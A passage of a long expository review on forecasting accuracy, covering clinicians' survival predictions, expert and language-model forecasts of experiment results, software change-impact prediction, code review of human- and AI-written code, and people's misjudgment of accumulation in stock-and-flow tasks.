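Clinicians were right much more often when they predicted "days" or "a year or more" than when they predicted "weeks" or "months". Base rates explain a good part of this for "a year or more", since random guesses of that answer would have been right 59 percent of the time. They explain very little of it for "days", where random guesses would have been right 10 percent of the time. Predictions of "weeks" and "months" were still the worst after adjusting for chance. Clinicians closed 22 percent of the gap between chance and perfect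 accuracy for "weeks" and 17 percent for "months", compared with 71 percent for "days" and 58 percent for "a year or more".

The shape of the categories would also make clinicians look more accurate at the shortest and longest ranges, even if their proportional errors were the same size at every range. A clinician who expects a patient to live for 29 days and answers "weeks" will be wrong if the patient lives for under 14 days or for 60 or more, roughly half or twice as long as expected. One who expects four days and answers "days" can't be wrong by overestimating, and will be wrong by underestimating only if the patient lives at least three and a half times as long as expected.

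A prediction that a patient will die within a few months can be correct and still give the family little idea of how long the patient has left. In the Netherlands, patients qualified for a package of end-of-life care if a doctor expected them to live less than 90 days. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* reports that 88 percent of these patients died within three months, but half died within 15 days.

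The figure for "days" is also high partly because clinicians were cautious about giving that answer. They predicted "days" for only 3 percent of patients, although 10 percent died within two weeks, and so missed three-quarters of the imminent deaths. Their "days" predictions were correct 80 percent of the time for cancer patients and 64 percent of the time for patients with respiratory disease. Cancer patients more often have a short, steady final decline, while lung patients may have several crises and survive most of them.

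The figure for "a year or more" is probably somewhat too high. Orlovic and colleagues counted every patient still alive when they extracted the data as having lived for a year, though they had followed some for only about four months. For the same reason, some of the "months" predictions that they counted as wrong may later have come true.

### Probabilities from one day to two months

Asking for a probability at several fixed dates avoids the problem of uneven categories. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) analysed such predictions from PiPS2, a study of 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales. For each patient, a doctor estimated the chance of surviving to each of six dates. The baseline in the table uses the whole group's survival rate at each date as the prediction for every patient.

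| Horizon | Patients still alive | Doctors' average probability | Doctors' Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97.5% | 95.5% | 0.016 | 0.024 | 34% |
| 3 days | 94.1% | 90.6% | 0.036 | 0.056 | 35% |
| 7 days | 86.3% | 83.2% | 0.070 | 0.118 | 41% |
| 15 days | 75.0% | 73.1% | 0.129 | 0.188 | 31% |
| 30 days | 60.3% | 58.2% | 0.169 | 0.239 | 29% |
| 60 days | 43.2% | 43.1% | 0.183 | 0.245 | 25% |

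The doctors' Brier score became eleven times worse between one day and 60 days, but most of that increase came from the base rate. Nearly everyone survives the first day, so almost any sensible forecast scores well. Skill fell much more gently, from a peak of 41 percent at a week to 25 percent at two months. (Stone and colleagues give skill figures that fall from 98 to 58 percent. Those figures match a baseline that expects every patient to be dead by each date, which is absurdly easy to beat on the first day.)

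These doctors were not too optimistic on average, and at short horizons they were slightly too pessimistic. Most were palliative care specialists, and two-thirds of the predictions came from doctors who had known the patient for less than a week. The form of the question may also have helped, since the same doctors were right only 32 percent of the time when they had to name the period in which the patient would die, mostly to the nearest week or two.

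There is less evidence on longer horizons. White and colleagues report that doctors in three studies separated patients who would survive six months from those who would not with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In another study, the AUC was 0.75 for survival to three months but only 0.57 for survival to a year. Glare and colleagues also found that predictions of more than six months had no predictive value for patients with terminal cancer, few of whom lived that long. The London clinicians, whose patients had many different illnesses, could still tell who was likely to live for a year.

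### Would you be surprised?

Many clinicians use a simpler test, asking themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, pooled 56 groups with 68,829 patients. For 69 percent of the patients who died, clinicians had said they would not be surprised.

The answers distinguish fairly well between patients who die within a year and those who don't. *Development of a Clinical Prediction Model for 1-Year Mortality* covers 867 people with advanced cancer. Among those whose death would not have surprised their clinician, 63 percent died within a year, compared with 18 percent of the others.

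Doctors' predictions of who will die, like economists' recession forecasts, may be no better than a simple rule. *The 'Surprise' Question in Haemato-Oncology* describes 672 patients with blood cancers and other cancers. For 81 of them, doctors said they would not be surprised if the patient died within a year, and 42 of these patients did. Of the other 591, 63 died within the year. Treated as predictions, the doctors' answers were right for 570 patients, while predicting that everyone would survive would have been right for 567.

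The share of warnings that are correct also depends heavily on how ill the patients are. *The Surprise Question* (Davis, 2024) discusses a study of elderly people admitted through an emergency department, in which clinicians were about 2.4 times as likely to say "not surprised" about patients who died as about patients who survived. If clinicians were equally good at telling patients apart in two other groups, 21 percent of their warnings would be correct in a group where 10 percent of patients die, and 62 percent in a group where 40 percent die. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care* reports that an earlier review found only 37 percent of warnings were correct, but that figure partly reflects how many of the patients were close to death.

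### Doctors and prognostic scores

A prognostic score combines facts such as symptoms, mobility and blood tests by a fixed formula. Like AI forecasts, these scores can be compared with human predictions to test whether people's errors were avoidable. In data on 981 patients, Glare and colleagues found that doctors' predictions explained 51 percent of the variation in survival, measured on a logarithmic scale. Five clinical facts, including loss of appetite and breathlessness, explained 35 percent. Combining the predictions with these facts raised the figure only to 54 percent, probably because doctors had already taken most of them into account.

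*The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* (Stone, Kalpakidou and colleagues, 2021) tested a score that uses blood results to predict whether patients will live for "days", "weeks" or "months or more". The score was right for 61 percent of patients, as was the agreed judgment of a doctor and a nurse. A version without blood tests was right for 56 percent, compared with 62 percent for the clinicians. *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions* (Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2021) tested four other scores on the same patients. None was better than the clinicians, and one was clearly worse.

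The scores also lost accuracy slowly as the horizon grew. The AUC for predicting survival fell from 0.84 at 14 days to 0.81 at 56 days when the scores included blood results, and from 0.83 to 0.78 when they did not.

The clinicians and the score with blood tests were equally accurate overall, but they often made mistakes about different patients. Both were right for 46 percent of patients and both were wrong for 23 percent. For the remaining 31 percent, only one was right, and each was right about equally often. Some of those correct predictions were surely luck, since there were only three categories to choose from. But the score uses fewer than 20 facts about each patient, and a model that used the full medical record might detect signs that both missed. The fact that clinicians only matched a short formula is therefore weak evidence that doctors have reached the limit of what anyone could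 predict.

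## Predicting the effect of a single intervention

A prediction of what an action will change is harder to check than a predicted date of death, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. Randomised experiments get around this by choosing at random who receives the intervention. If the groups are large, they will be much alike on average, so the control group, which doesn't receive the intervention, shows roughly how the others would have fared without it. Suppose gym members who get reminders go 1.7 times a week, while the control group goes 1.5 times. Someone who predicted 1.5 visits for both groups would be exactly right about the control group and only 12 percent too low for the other, but would have missed the whole effect of the reminders.

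### Ten minutes of keystrokes

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) paid nearly 10,000 online workers a dollar each to press "a" and "b" alternately for ten minutes, with a point for each pair. The instructions came in 18 versions, each with a different motive, such as a bonus, a delayed bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. Economists and psychologists saw the average scores for three versions (no bonus, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points) and predicted the averages for the other 15.

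The average forecast of the 208 experts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by about 93 points, or 5 percent of a typical score. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and 96 percent of them were less accurate than the average forecast. Averaging five experts' forecasts cut the error to 114 points, and averaging 20 cut it to 99. The experts shared most of the remaining error, so asking more of them would have helped very little.

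The most cited experts were no more accurate than the others, although the experts had expected them to be. Full professors and people who had published on the motive in question were no more accurate either. Students and online workers made larger errors than the experts but ranked the 15 versions equally well. In each group, an individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. When the forecasts in each group were averaged, the correlation was 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the experts.

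DellaVigna and Pope explain this with a model that has two types of forecaster. One type has little bias, while the other is more erratic and guesses about 190 points too low on every prediction. They estimate that about two-thirds of the online workers belonged to the second type, but only a tenth of the experts. Guessing too low on everything makes the predicted scores less accurate without changing their order.

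The correlation of 0.77 is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had already seen three results. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, drew straight lines between those three scores and predicted the others from the rate of pay alone, ignoring delays, comparisons and wording. Individual economists were no more accurate than this method, though their average forecast almost certainly was, since its typical error was 45 percent smaller than an individual's. The economists tended to overestimate psychological effects. For example, they predicted that delaying the bonus by two weeks would lower the score by 71 points, but the actual drop was 25.

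### Four weeks of gym visits

In a much larger experiment, described in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katy Milkman and colleagues tested 54 digital programmes to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists designed the programmes, which each lasted four weeks. About 45 percent of the programmes clearly raised attendance, by 9 to 27 percent, and the best one gave small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Outside forecasters (547 of them, including 301 laypeople, according to Inverse's *Habit Forming*) failed to predict which programmes would work best.

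Bowen compared some of these forecasts, and those from two other studies, with a prediction that every intervention would have no effect. All three studies tested nudges, which are small changes in wording, timing or rewards meant to influence behaviour. The forecasters were practitioners for the gym programmes, business-school academics for the flu vaccinations, and a mixture for the trials by "nudge units", teams whose job is to test such changes. The last column is the square of the forecasters' average overestimate.

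| | Average effect predicted | Average effect measured | Squared error, one forecaster | Squared error, "no effect" | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes (extra visits per week) | 2.5 | 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 | 5.4 |
| Text messages about flu vaccination (extra people vaccinated per 100) | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Trials by two nudge units (percentage points) | 5.0 | 1.6 | 54.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 |

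Averaging forecasts can't bring the squared error below the squared bias. In all three studies, the squared bias alone is larger than the squared error of predicting "no effect", so even the average of all the forecasts would have been less accurate than that prediction. The difference is small for flu vaccination and, with only 24 forecasters, could be due to chance. For the gym programmes, nearly all of the error was bias.

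The forecasters did worse than a rule that always predicts "no effect", even though that rule has flaws of its own. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) report in *A guide to megastudies* that all 22 flu messages raised vaccination rates, so the rule was wrong about every one. It also can't help anyone choose a message, because it predicts the same result for all of them. When choosing between interventions, the forecasters' failure to rank the gym programmes matters more than their overestimating the effects.

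### Why gym visits were harder to predict

The gym programmes seem to have differed very little in how well they worked. If every programme had had the average effect of one extra visit every six weeks, a forecast of "no effect" would have had a squared error of 0.028. The actual error was 0.03, which leaves almost nothing for differences between programmes. When true differences are this small, much of the measured ranking is due to chance. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 visits a week and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Even predictions based on every true effect would then have a correlation of only 0.45 with the results. Chance may also explain the puzzling finding, noted in Inverse, that members responded better to 125 bonus points for returning after a missed workout than to 225.

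In the keystroke experiment, Bowen estimated that chance left an uncertainty of only about 27 points in each average score, far less than the experts' errors. The three known scores gave the experts a sense of scale.

The setting probably mattered too. A worker typing for ten minutes has little to respond to except the task and the bonus, while a gym member over four weeks also has to deal with work, illness, bad weather and changes of mood. Bowen suggests that forecasters think about the message and forget everything that competes with it, which would explain why they nearly always overestimate its effect.

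Other studies fall between these two results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was "quite predictive" of the true effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected forecasts from 863 academics about seven large trials. Only 65 percent of individuals correctly identified which of two policies worked better, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

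People can also do worse than guessing. In *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, participants judged whether various measures would stop people from favouring the good-looking. They were right less often than chance on three of the measures.

### Features that companies expected to work

Technology companies run far more experiments than academics do. In an A/B test, a website shows some visitors the current version and others a version with one change. Kohavi (2012), whose team built Microsoft's testing system, reported that only a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve. According to an O'Reilly book, another third made no difference and the rest did harm. Kohavi (2014) put the failure rate at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, at 80 to 90 percent and noted that the product was already well optimised.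 When he later worked at Airbnb, 8 percent of the search relevance team's experiments succeeded, according to the newsletter Product Growth.

These figures are weaker evidence of poor foresight than they look, because the teams did not state probabilities. Kohavi points out that teams build features because they believe the features are useful, but a team may well build one that it gives a one in five chance of success if the test takes little work and a success would be very valuable. Companies can also test only some kinds of ideas this way, mostly changes to pages, messages and advertisements.

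Some of the reported successes are also flukes. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of real improvements, and 2.5 percent of useless changes look like improvements by chance. If 8 percent of tests show an improvement, about 7 percent of the ideas really work, and nearly three in ten of the apparent successes are flukes.

Most of these tests provide little evidence about the distant future. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* advises companies to judge an experiment by something they can measure in the short term, such as the number of days on which people use the product. A claim that a gain in that number will last three years is a further prediction, which companies usually make without a test.

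### Effects that appear years later

An effect can vanish soon after the intervention ends. In the gym study, 45 percent of the programmes had a measurable effect during the four weeks they ran, but only 8 percent had one afterwards. Small lasting effects are hard to detect, so the true share that had lasting effects may be higher. Anyone predicting a long-run effect has to judge both how large the effect will be at first and how much of it will last.

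The most direct evidence on how well people predict the effect of a single intervention comes from *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), in which David Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven randomised trials, each with results from at least five years after the start. When people made their forecasts, the trials had published early results, typically from the second year, but not their later ones. A forecast for year ten therefore typically extended eight years beyond the published results, but Bernard could still score it within months.

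Academics and experienced forecasters were both more accurate than laypeople, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. The experienced forecasters did better than the academics when the score took account of the range of effects they thought likely, but their single best guesses were no better. Every group was overconfident. Giving people details of the intervention or its location did not clearly improve their forecasts.

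Bernard also wanted to find out how fast accuracy falls with the horizon, but the findings he reported on Manifund are about who forecasts best and include no rate of decline. Seven trials could give only a rough estimate anyway, because a five-year trial of one programme and a ten-year trial of another differ in much more than length. So there is good evidence that people predict effects poorly five to ten years ahead, but not that they do much worse than at one month, since the one-month gym forecasts were already very poor.

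Statistical methods also have difficulty with long horizons. The surrogate index uses other data to estimate how early outcomes, such as school attendance, relate to later ones, such as earnings, and then predicts a programme's long-run effect from its early results. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* tested this on nine long trials in development economics and found that the predictions were too low on average. That could happen if a programme also helps in ways that the early measurements don't capture. Other methods predict one period at a time and use each prediction as an input for the next, so early errors carry forward and can grow, as *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes. Assuming that the effect will stay constant keeps the predictions from becoming more scattered in this way, but it produced more bias in that paper's tests.

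If forecasts become less reliable with time, a sensible person will also trust them less. Suppose that the true effects of similar interventions are centred on zero with variance v, and that a forecast at horizon h has an unbiased random error with variance e(h). With normal distributions, the best estimate is

forecast × v / (v + e(h))

Suppose v is 4 and the error variance is 4 after one year and 36 after ten. A forecast effect of 5 points then shrinks to an estimate of 2.5 points at one year and 0.5 at ten. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* applies this reasoning to the very long run. Its preferred, best-case estimate is that a forecast keeps a tenth of its original value after 561 years, although the author warns that this result is highly uncertain and sensitive to the choice of model. That estimate seems far too optimistic for nudges. The gym forecasts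 exaggerated the average effect about fifteenfold within four weeks, mostly because of bias, which the formula leaves out.

### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Researchers have recently started using AI language models to predict experimental results. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes the largest test up to then, in which Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was similarly high for unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training. GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters. But its predictions correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments, which test interventions in everyday life.

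People also predicted effects more accurately for a short, controlled task than for gym visits, so part of the difficulty is probably specific to field experiments. But GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models, so its low score doesn't show how well a current model would do.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports better results. Models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics publications with 78 percent accuracy, though they had more trouble with experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the experiments were published, some of them may have been described in the models' training data. The 78 percent is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If, for example, 70 percent of the experiments had found that the intervention worked, always predicting success would have been 70 percent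 accurate.

Training a model on past experiments can improve its predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies the model had not seen, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 26 percent better than before the training. But matching people's answers doesn't show that a model can predict an effect, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues in its title. A model could closely imitate both groups in an experiment and still miss the difference between them, like the forecaster who predicted 1.5 gym visits for everyone.

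## Foreseeing what a software change will break

A software change is also a single intervention, and its effects are unusually easy to check afterwards. Developers can run the old and new versions of a program on the same input and compare the results, which nobody can do with a patient or a gym member. Predicting the effects is much harder, even for tiny changes. *Impact Analysis*, a textbook chapter by Jönsson and Lindvall, mentions that by 1983 some of the most expensive programming errors in the world had each come from changing one digit in a working program.

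### How a change spreads

Suppose a function lists orders with the newest first, and a developer changes it to put the largest first. Another function, which reports the first entry as the latest order, now gives wrong results. The developer has to edit that function too, and this edit may affect the functions that call it. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) uses a similar example of a changed sorting rule. Here the horizon is the number of steps, from one piece of code to the next, between the original change and the code it affects.

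The impact set is everything that a change affects. Precision is the share of the predicted parts that are in this set, and recall is the share of the set that was predicted. If a developer names five files, and four of them are among the ten that have to change, precision is 80 percent and recall is 40 percent. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 53 percent here.

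A developer could reach perfect recall by listing everything a change might conceivably affect, but the list would often be useless. Jönsson and Lindvall draw a system of six parts with a few links between them. Every part is linked to every other, directly or through other parts, so any change could in principle affect the whole system.

A more useful method, which they trace to a 1972 paper by Haney, gives each link a probability that a change at one end will force a change at the other. Suppose every module of a large program has links to four others, and each link has a 15 percent chance of passing a change on. One edit then forces 0.6 further edits on average, each of which forces another 0.6, and the total is 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.22 + …, or 1.5 extra edits. The total rises to 4 extra edits if the chance per link is 20 percent, and to 24 extra edits if it is 24 percent. Someone who slightly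 underestimates how closely the modules depend on each other will therefore expect far too little work.

Some effects don't follow links. For example, switching to a protocol that sends more data can slow down a whole system even though no single component has a traceable fault.

### Ericsson developers and their own system

The best-known test of developers' foresight took place at the Swedish telecom company Ericsson. *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) followed a project there for four years and two releases. Before work on a release began, developers predicted which classes (units of code that group related data and functions) each new requirement would affect. The project team used these predictions to estimate costs and decide which requirements to accept.

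Jönsson and Lindvall report that the developers of a system with 136 classes predicted changes to 30 of the classes. All 30 changed, but so did 64 others, so precision was 100 percent and recall was 32 percent.

The developers were right about 72 of the 136 classes, counting the 42 that they correctly left off the list. Predicting that every class would change would have been right about 94, but it would not have helped identify which classes would change. The developers had some ability to do this, since all 30 classes they picked changed, compared with about 21 expected if they had picked 30 at random.

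The perfect precision slightly overstates how accurate the predictions were, because some classes that developers listed under one requirement changed only because of another. Jönsson and Lindvall think this happened because nobody had to carry out a requirement in the way the original analysis proposed. Part of the impact set therefore depended on design decisions that no one had made yet. For individual requirements, the number of classes that changed was between one and seven times the number predicted. Some requirements that looked small turned out to be large, and vice versa, so the predictions would have misled anyone choosing between requirements by cost.

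The developers did not know how inaccurate their predictions were. In a companion paper on the same system, *Traceability aspects of impact analysis in object-oriented systems*, Lindvall and Sandahl report that the developers felt sure they had the number of classes right but were less sure about the hours of work. They usually asked a knowledgeable colleague, because they found the design documents too short on detail.

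A later paper, *Leveraging Historical Associations between Requirements and Source Code to Identify Impacted Classes* (2018), reports that the Ericsson developers had an average recall of 76 percent and a precision of 96 percent. This recall is far above the earlier 32 percent, perhaps because it covers another release or averages over requirements. In both accounts, the developers' mistakes were mostly omissions.

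Jönsson and Lindvall recommend making a pessimistic prediction alongside the optimistic one, and expecting the actual change to fall between the two. They add that developers often can't believe the pessimistic prediction, because it covers so much of the system. At Ericsson, a prediction that two-thirds of the classes would change would have been about right.

### Tracing links and recognising them

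Developers may miss an affected class because they don't think of it, or because they consider it and wrongly dismiss it. An experiment in *A comparison of programmers' opinions in change impact analysis* (Tóth, 2010) helps to separate these two causes. Eleven programmers, mostly students, examined a small file-synchronising program that none of them knew. For each of seven functions, they had to find everything that changing it could affect.

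The programmers first traced dependencies outward one link at a time, using a tool that showed only the next step. Later they saw a list of every dependency that any programmer or any of several algorithms had found, and said which ones they thought were real.

| Kind of dependency | Number found by the algorithm | Share the average programmer found by tracing | Share the average programmer accepted from the list |
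|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, direct or through other functions | 15 | 22% | 49% |
| Flow of data or control | 13 | 12% | 36% |
| Code that can run after the changed code | 62 | 22% | 31% |
| Classes that changed together in at least 40% of past edits | 37 | 19% | 33% |

The programmers recognised about twice as many call dependencies from a list as they had found for themselves. Tóth suggests that people who trace links step by step have to remember their path and easily lose track of it. The standard was also lower for the list, since "I think there is a dependency" counted as a yes.

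The programmers disagreed widely. One found six dependencies by tracing, and another found 39. On average, only about 40 percent of the dependencies a programmer named in either round appeared in both, mostly because people added new ones from the list. None of this measures accuracy, because nobody changed the program. A link found by an algorithm is only a possible route for a change to spread, so a programmer may have been right to reject it.

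### Predicting ripple effects by tool

The simplest tools follow a call graph, a map of which functions call each other, outward from the edit. They miss dependencies such as two files that must use the same date format when neither calls the other. Oliva (2023), in *Sobre a Conexão entre Dependências Estruturais e Mudanças no Software*, concluded that changes do not seem to spread mainly through links visible in the structure of the code.

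A program's history can reveal some of the hidden links. If developers have nearly always edited two files together, a tool can suggest the second to anyone who edits the first. Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues built such a tool, called ROSE, and tested it in *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes*. Given the first edit, it predicted 26 percent of the other files that developers went on to change, and 15 percent of the exact functions or variables.

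The fuller version of *Mining version histories to guide software changes* reports that, in eight open-source projects, ROSE's top three suggestions included a correct location more than 70 percent of the time. ROSE could achieve this even with low recall. If a developer has to edit ten more places and the top three suggestions include only one of them, ROSE has succeeded by this measure, but the developer still has to find the other nine.

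Ahmed Hassan and Richard Holt compared several sources of information on five large open-source systems, and past changes gave the best recall. They combined this history with information about the structure of the code to reduce false alarms. History can't help with new code. *Exploring the effects of history length and age on mining software change*, which covers 19 systems, reports that the length and age of the records can significantly affect the results.

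Recent tools add language models. Stengg and colleagues manually sorted 263 sets of edits from 22 open-source projects, separating the edits that fixed a reported bug from the further edits that the fix made necessary. Their system, katIA, was given the bug report and the original fix and had to identify the further edits. It traced the structure of the code to produce a list, then had three AI agents revise it. The revised list had an F1 score of 33.3 percent. An earlier system, RIPPLE, had scored 25 percent on a different selection of edits. GPT-5 with simple prompts and no tracing had a median score of zero.

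KatIA's agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so current agents may well do better. The Ericsson developers' F1 score works out at 48 percent, but this doesn't show that people are better than these tools, because the tasks were different. Most classes in the Ericsson system changed, so naming every class would have scored 82 percent. Stengg and colleagues' task was to pick out particular functions, variables and classes from whole programs.

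The scoring is also weak because it treats whatever the developers edited as the correct answer. If a tool flagged a function that a developer had forgotten to update, it would lose points for a false alarm, even though developers would most want to know about such omissions.

### Foreseeing where the bugs will be

Knowing which parts will change is different from knowing which will go wrong. Tomaszewski, Håkansson and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical models vs. expert estimation for fault prediction in modified code*, asked eleven experts at Ericsson to rank the modified components of two large systems by the number of faults per line. The competing model was about as simple as a model can be. For each class, it used the formula

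expected faults = 0.002 × lines added or modified + 0.018

and divided the result by the size of the class. A class with 100 new or modified lines would have 0.22 expected faults, and one with 1,000 would have about 2.

On the first system, the experts had about six years' experience, but inspecting code in the model's order would still have improved on a random order three times as much as inspecting it in the best expert's order. The experts also met to agree on a joint ranking, which was one of the worst. On the second system, where the experts had at most a year's experience, they matched the model for the first 15 percent of the code and then fell behind.

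The model had the advantage of working with individual classes, which the experts found too numerous to judge. A version limited to whole components still beat every expert on the first system, but was only about as good as the best expert on the second. The size of the systems was a bigger difficulty for the experts. On the first, each expert ranked five to eight of the 35 components and had no opinion about the rest. The experts may have been better at spotting the most serious faults, but the study did not measure this.

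Developers seem to judge their own changes better, at least when the changes stand alone. In *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes* (Shihab, Hassan and colleagues, 2012), more than 450 developers at Research In Motion, the maker of BlackBerry phones, marked their changes as risky or not when they submitted them. Only 3.1 percent of the changes marked "not risky" introduced a bug.

It is hard to know how much foresight that took, because the company kept the overall bug rate confidential. If 4 percent of all changes introduced bugs, developers who applied the label at random would have been right 96 percent of the time. The developers also labelled only about 40 percent of their changes.

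Of the changes that developers wrongly thought safe, 70.8 percent were linked to other changes, for example because they relied on something a colleague had recently modified. Only 7.4 percent of the changes they correctly thought safe had such links. Combined with the overall bug rate of 3.1 percent, these figures imply that a "not risky" change had about a 1 percent chance of introducing a bug if it stood alone and about a 23 percent chance if it was linked to others. The developers had recorded the links themselves, so they misjudged the risk despite knowing about the connections.

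Linked changes may also have been larger or in more troublesome parts of the program, so the links may not explain the whole difference. In a model predicting which changes introduced bugs, the number of lines added was the only important factor. Size is a good predictor across thousands of changes, but it would not help anyone foresee a disastrous one-digit edit.

Shihab and colleagues also trained models to identify changes that their developers had marked as risky, and the models found about two-thirds of them. Because the models were predicting developers' opinions, this result doesn't show that the models could predict harm.

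### What reviewers overlook

Many teams have a second developer read each change before it is added to the program. Much like an overseer who scores one step of an agent's work, the reviewer sees the change before most of its consequences have occurred. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists three purposes of review besides finding bugs: enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team informed.

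Researchers can test reviewers by planting a fault in a change and asking people to review it. In the experiment for *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), the faults were security holes that would let an attacker misuse the program by typing in specially chosen text. The code on the screen contained everything a reviewer needed to find the hole and see how to exploit it. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that in one such experiment, several developers missed a well-known vulnerability that was easy to detect. When the researchers told other developers that the change contained a vulnerability, many of them found it.

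The reviewers who missed the vulnerability had enough information, and probably enough knowledge, but were looking for something else. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested a remedy on 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years' professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the faults in the code.

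Taken literally, an eightfold rise means at most one in eight reviewers found a vulnerability without the instruction. If the figure refers to odds, as such results often do, the share could have risen from 20 to 67 percent. Either way, the instruction helped because the researchers knew what kind of fault was there, whereas a reviewer who has to watch for every kind can't focus on all of them.

Finding the planted faults in these experiments was easier than predicting ripple effects, because the faults were visible in the changed lines. A function that relied on the old sorting order may be in a file the reviewer never opens. Reviewers who miss faults in the changed lines are unlikely to do better with faults elsewhere in the code.

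### Reviewing code written by AI

*The End of Code Review* argues that human review of AI-written code provides no real assurance, because people reading changes on a screen are badly placed to catch the errors such code may contain and can't keep up with the volume. It proposes having AI agents review the code instead, since they can examine every change without getting tired, and cites research in which AI reviewers' defect reports were about as good as trained people's.

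AI reviewers look less effective in records of actual reviews. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5 percent of those made by people. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human suggestions did. More than 95 percent of the agents' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while human reviewers also asked about testing, explained things and tried to understand the change.

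A low adoption rate doesn't prove that the suggestions were wrong. Developers may trust a colleague more than a machine, or find a colleague harder to ignore. The agents may also have made many correct suggestions that were too minor to be worth implementing.

The same study found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion when AI had written the code. They may have been more careful with it, or the code may have had more problems or been harder to follow. The extra discussion doesn't show that they caught more faults. To measure that, researchers would have to plant the same faults in code written by people and by AI, and count how many the reviewers find in each. Some of the faults should have effects that appear only in other files.

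## Misjudging delays, accumulation and exponential growth

A developer may fail to foresee the effects of a change because some of the links are hidden, but people also make large errors about tiny systems in which they can see every part. Psychologists have traced many of these errors to three features of these systems: accumulation, delays and feedback.

### Taps, drains and delays

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a bathtub. A flow is what adds to the stock or drains it. Suppose a tub holds 50 litres, the tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 6. The tub gains 4 litres a minute, so it holds 70 litres after five minutes. If someone turns the tap down to 8 litres a minute, the water still rises, but by only 2 litres a minute. It falls only if the tap adds less than the drain removes.

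A delay is the time between an action and its effect. If hot water takes 20 seconds to reach a shower, an impatient person may keep turning the tap and get scalded. Feedback occurs when a change affects its own later course. For example, if a bathtub's drain removes a tenth of the water each minute, a fuller tub drains faster, and with the tap running at 10 litres a minute the volume settles at 100 litres. Feedback can also speed up a change, as when each person with an infection passes it on to several others.

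### People in a department store

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman used a task with one stock, two flows, and no delay or feedback. People saw a graph of how many customers entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. They had to say when the most people entered, when the most left, and when the store was fullest and emptiest.

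Working out when the store is fullest and emptiest requires no arithmetic. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and after that more leave than enter, so the store is fullest at minute 13. The later losses are clearly larger than the earlier gains, so it is emptiest at the end.

The 173 people who took the main test were graduate students, mostly at MIT, and all had studied calculus. About 95 percent correctly said when the most people entered and when the most left, so they could read the graph. But only 44 percent knew when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answers were minute 8, when arrivals most exceeded departures, and minute 17, when departures most exceeded arrivals.

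These students seem to have assumed that a stock follows its flow, as if a bathtub were fullest when the tap runs hardest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic. To test it, they gave 282 other students graphs of the two flows and asked them to sketch the number of people in the store. About 80 percent drew the right shape when the gap between the flows was constant. This fell to 53 percent when the gap changed at a steady rate, and to 34 percent when it followed a curve. Of the wrong sketches, 71 percent copied the shape of the inflow or the gap.

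The same mistake can lead people to predict a change in the wrong direction. When Cronin and colleagues wrote, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them, so a small cut in emissions would have slowed the rise in concentrations without stopping it. But in earlier experiments, most adults expected concentrations to fall when emissions fell.

### Whether the question is to blame

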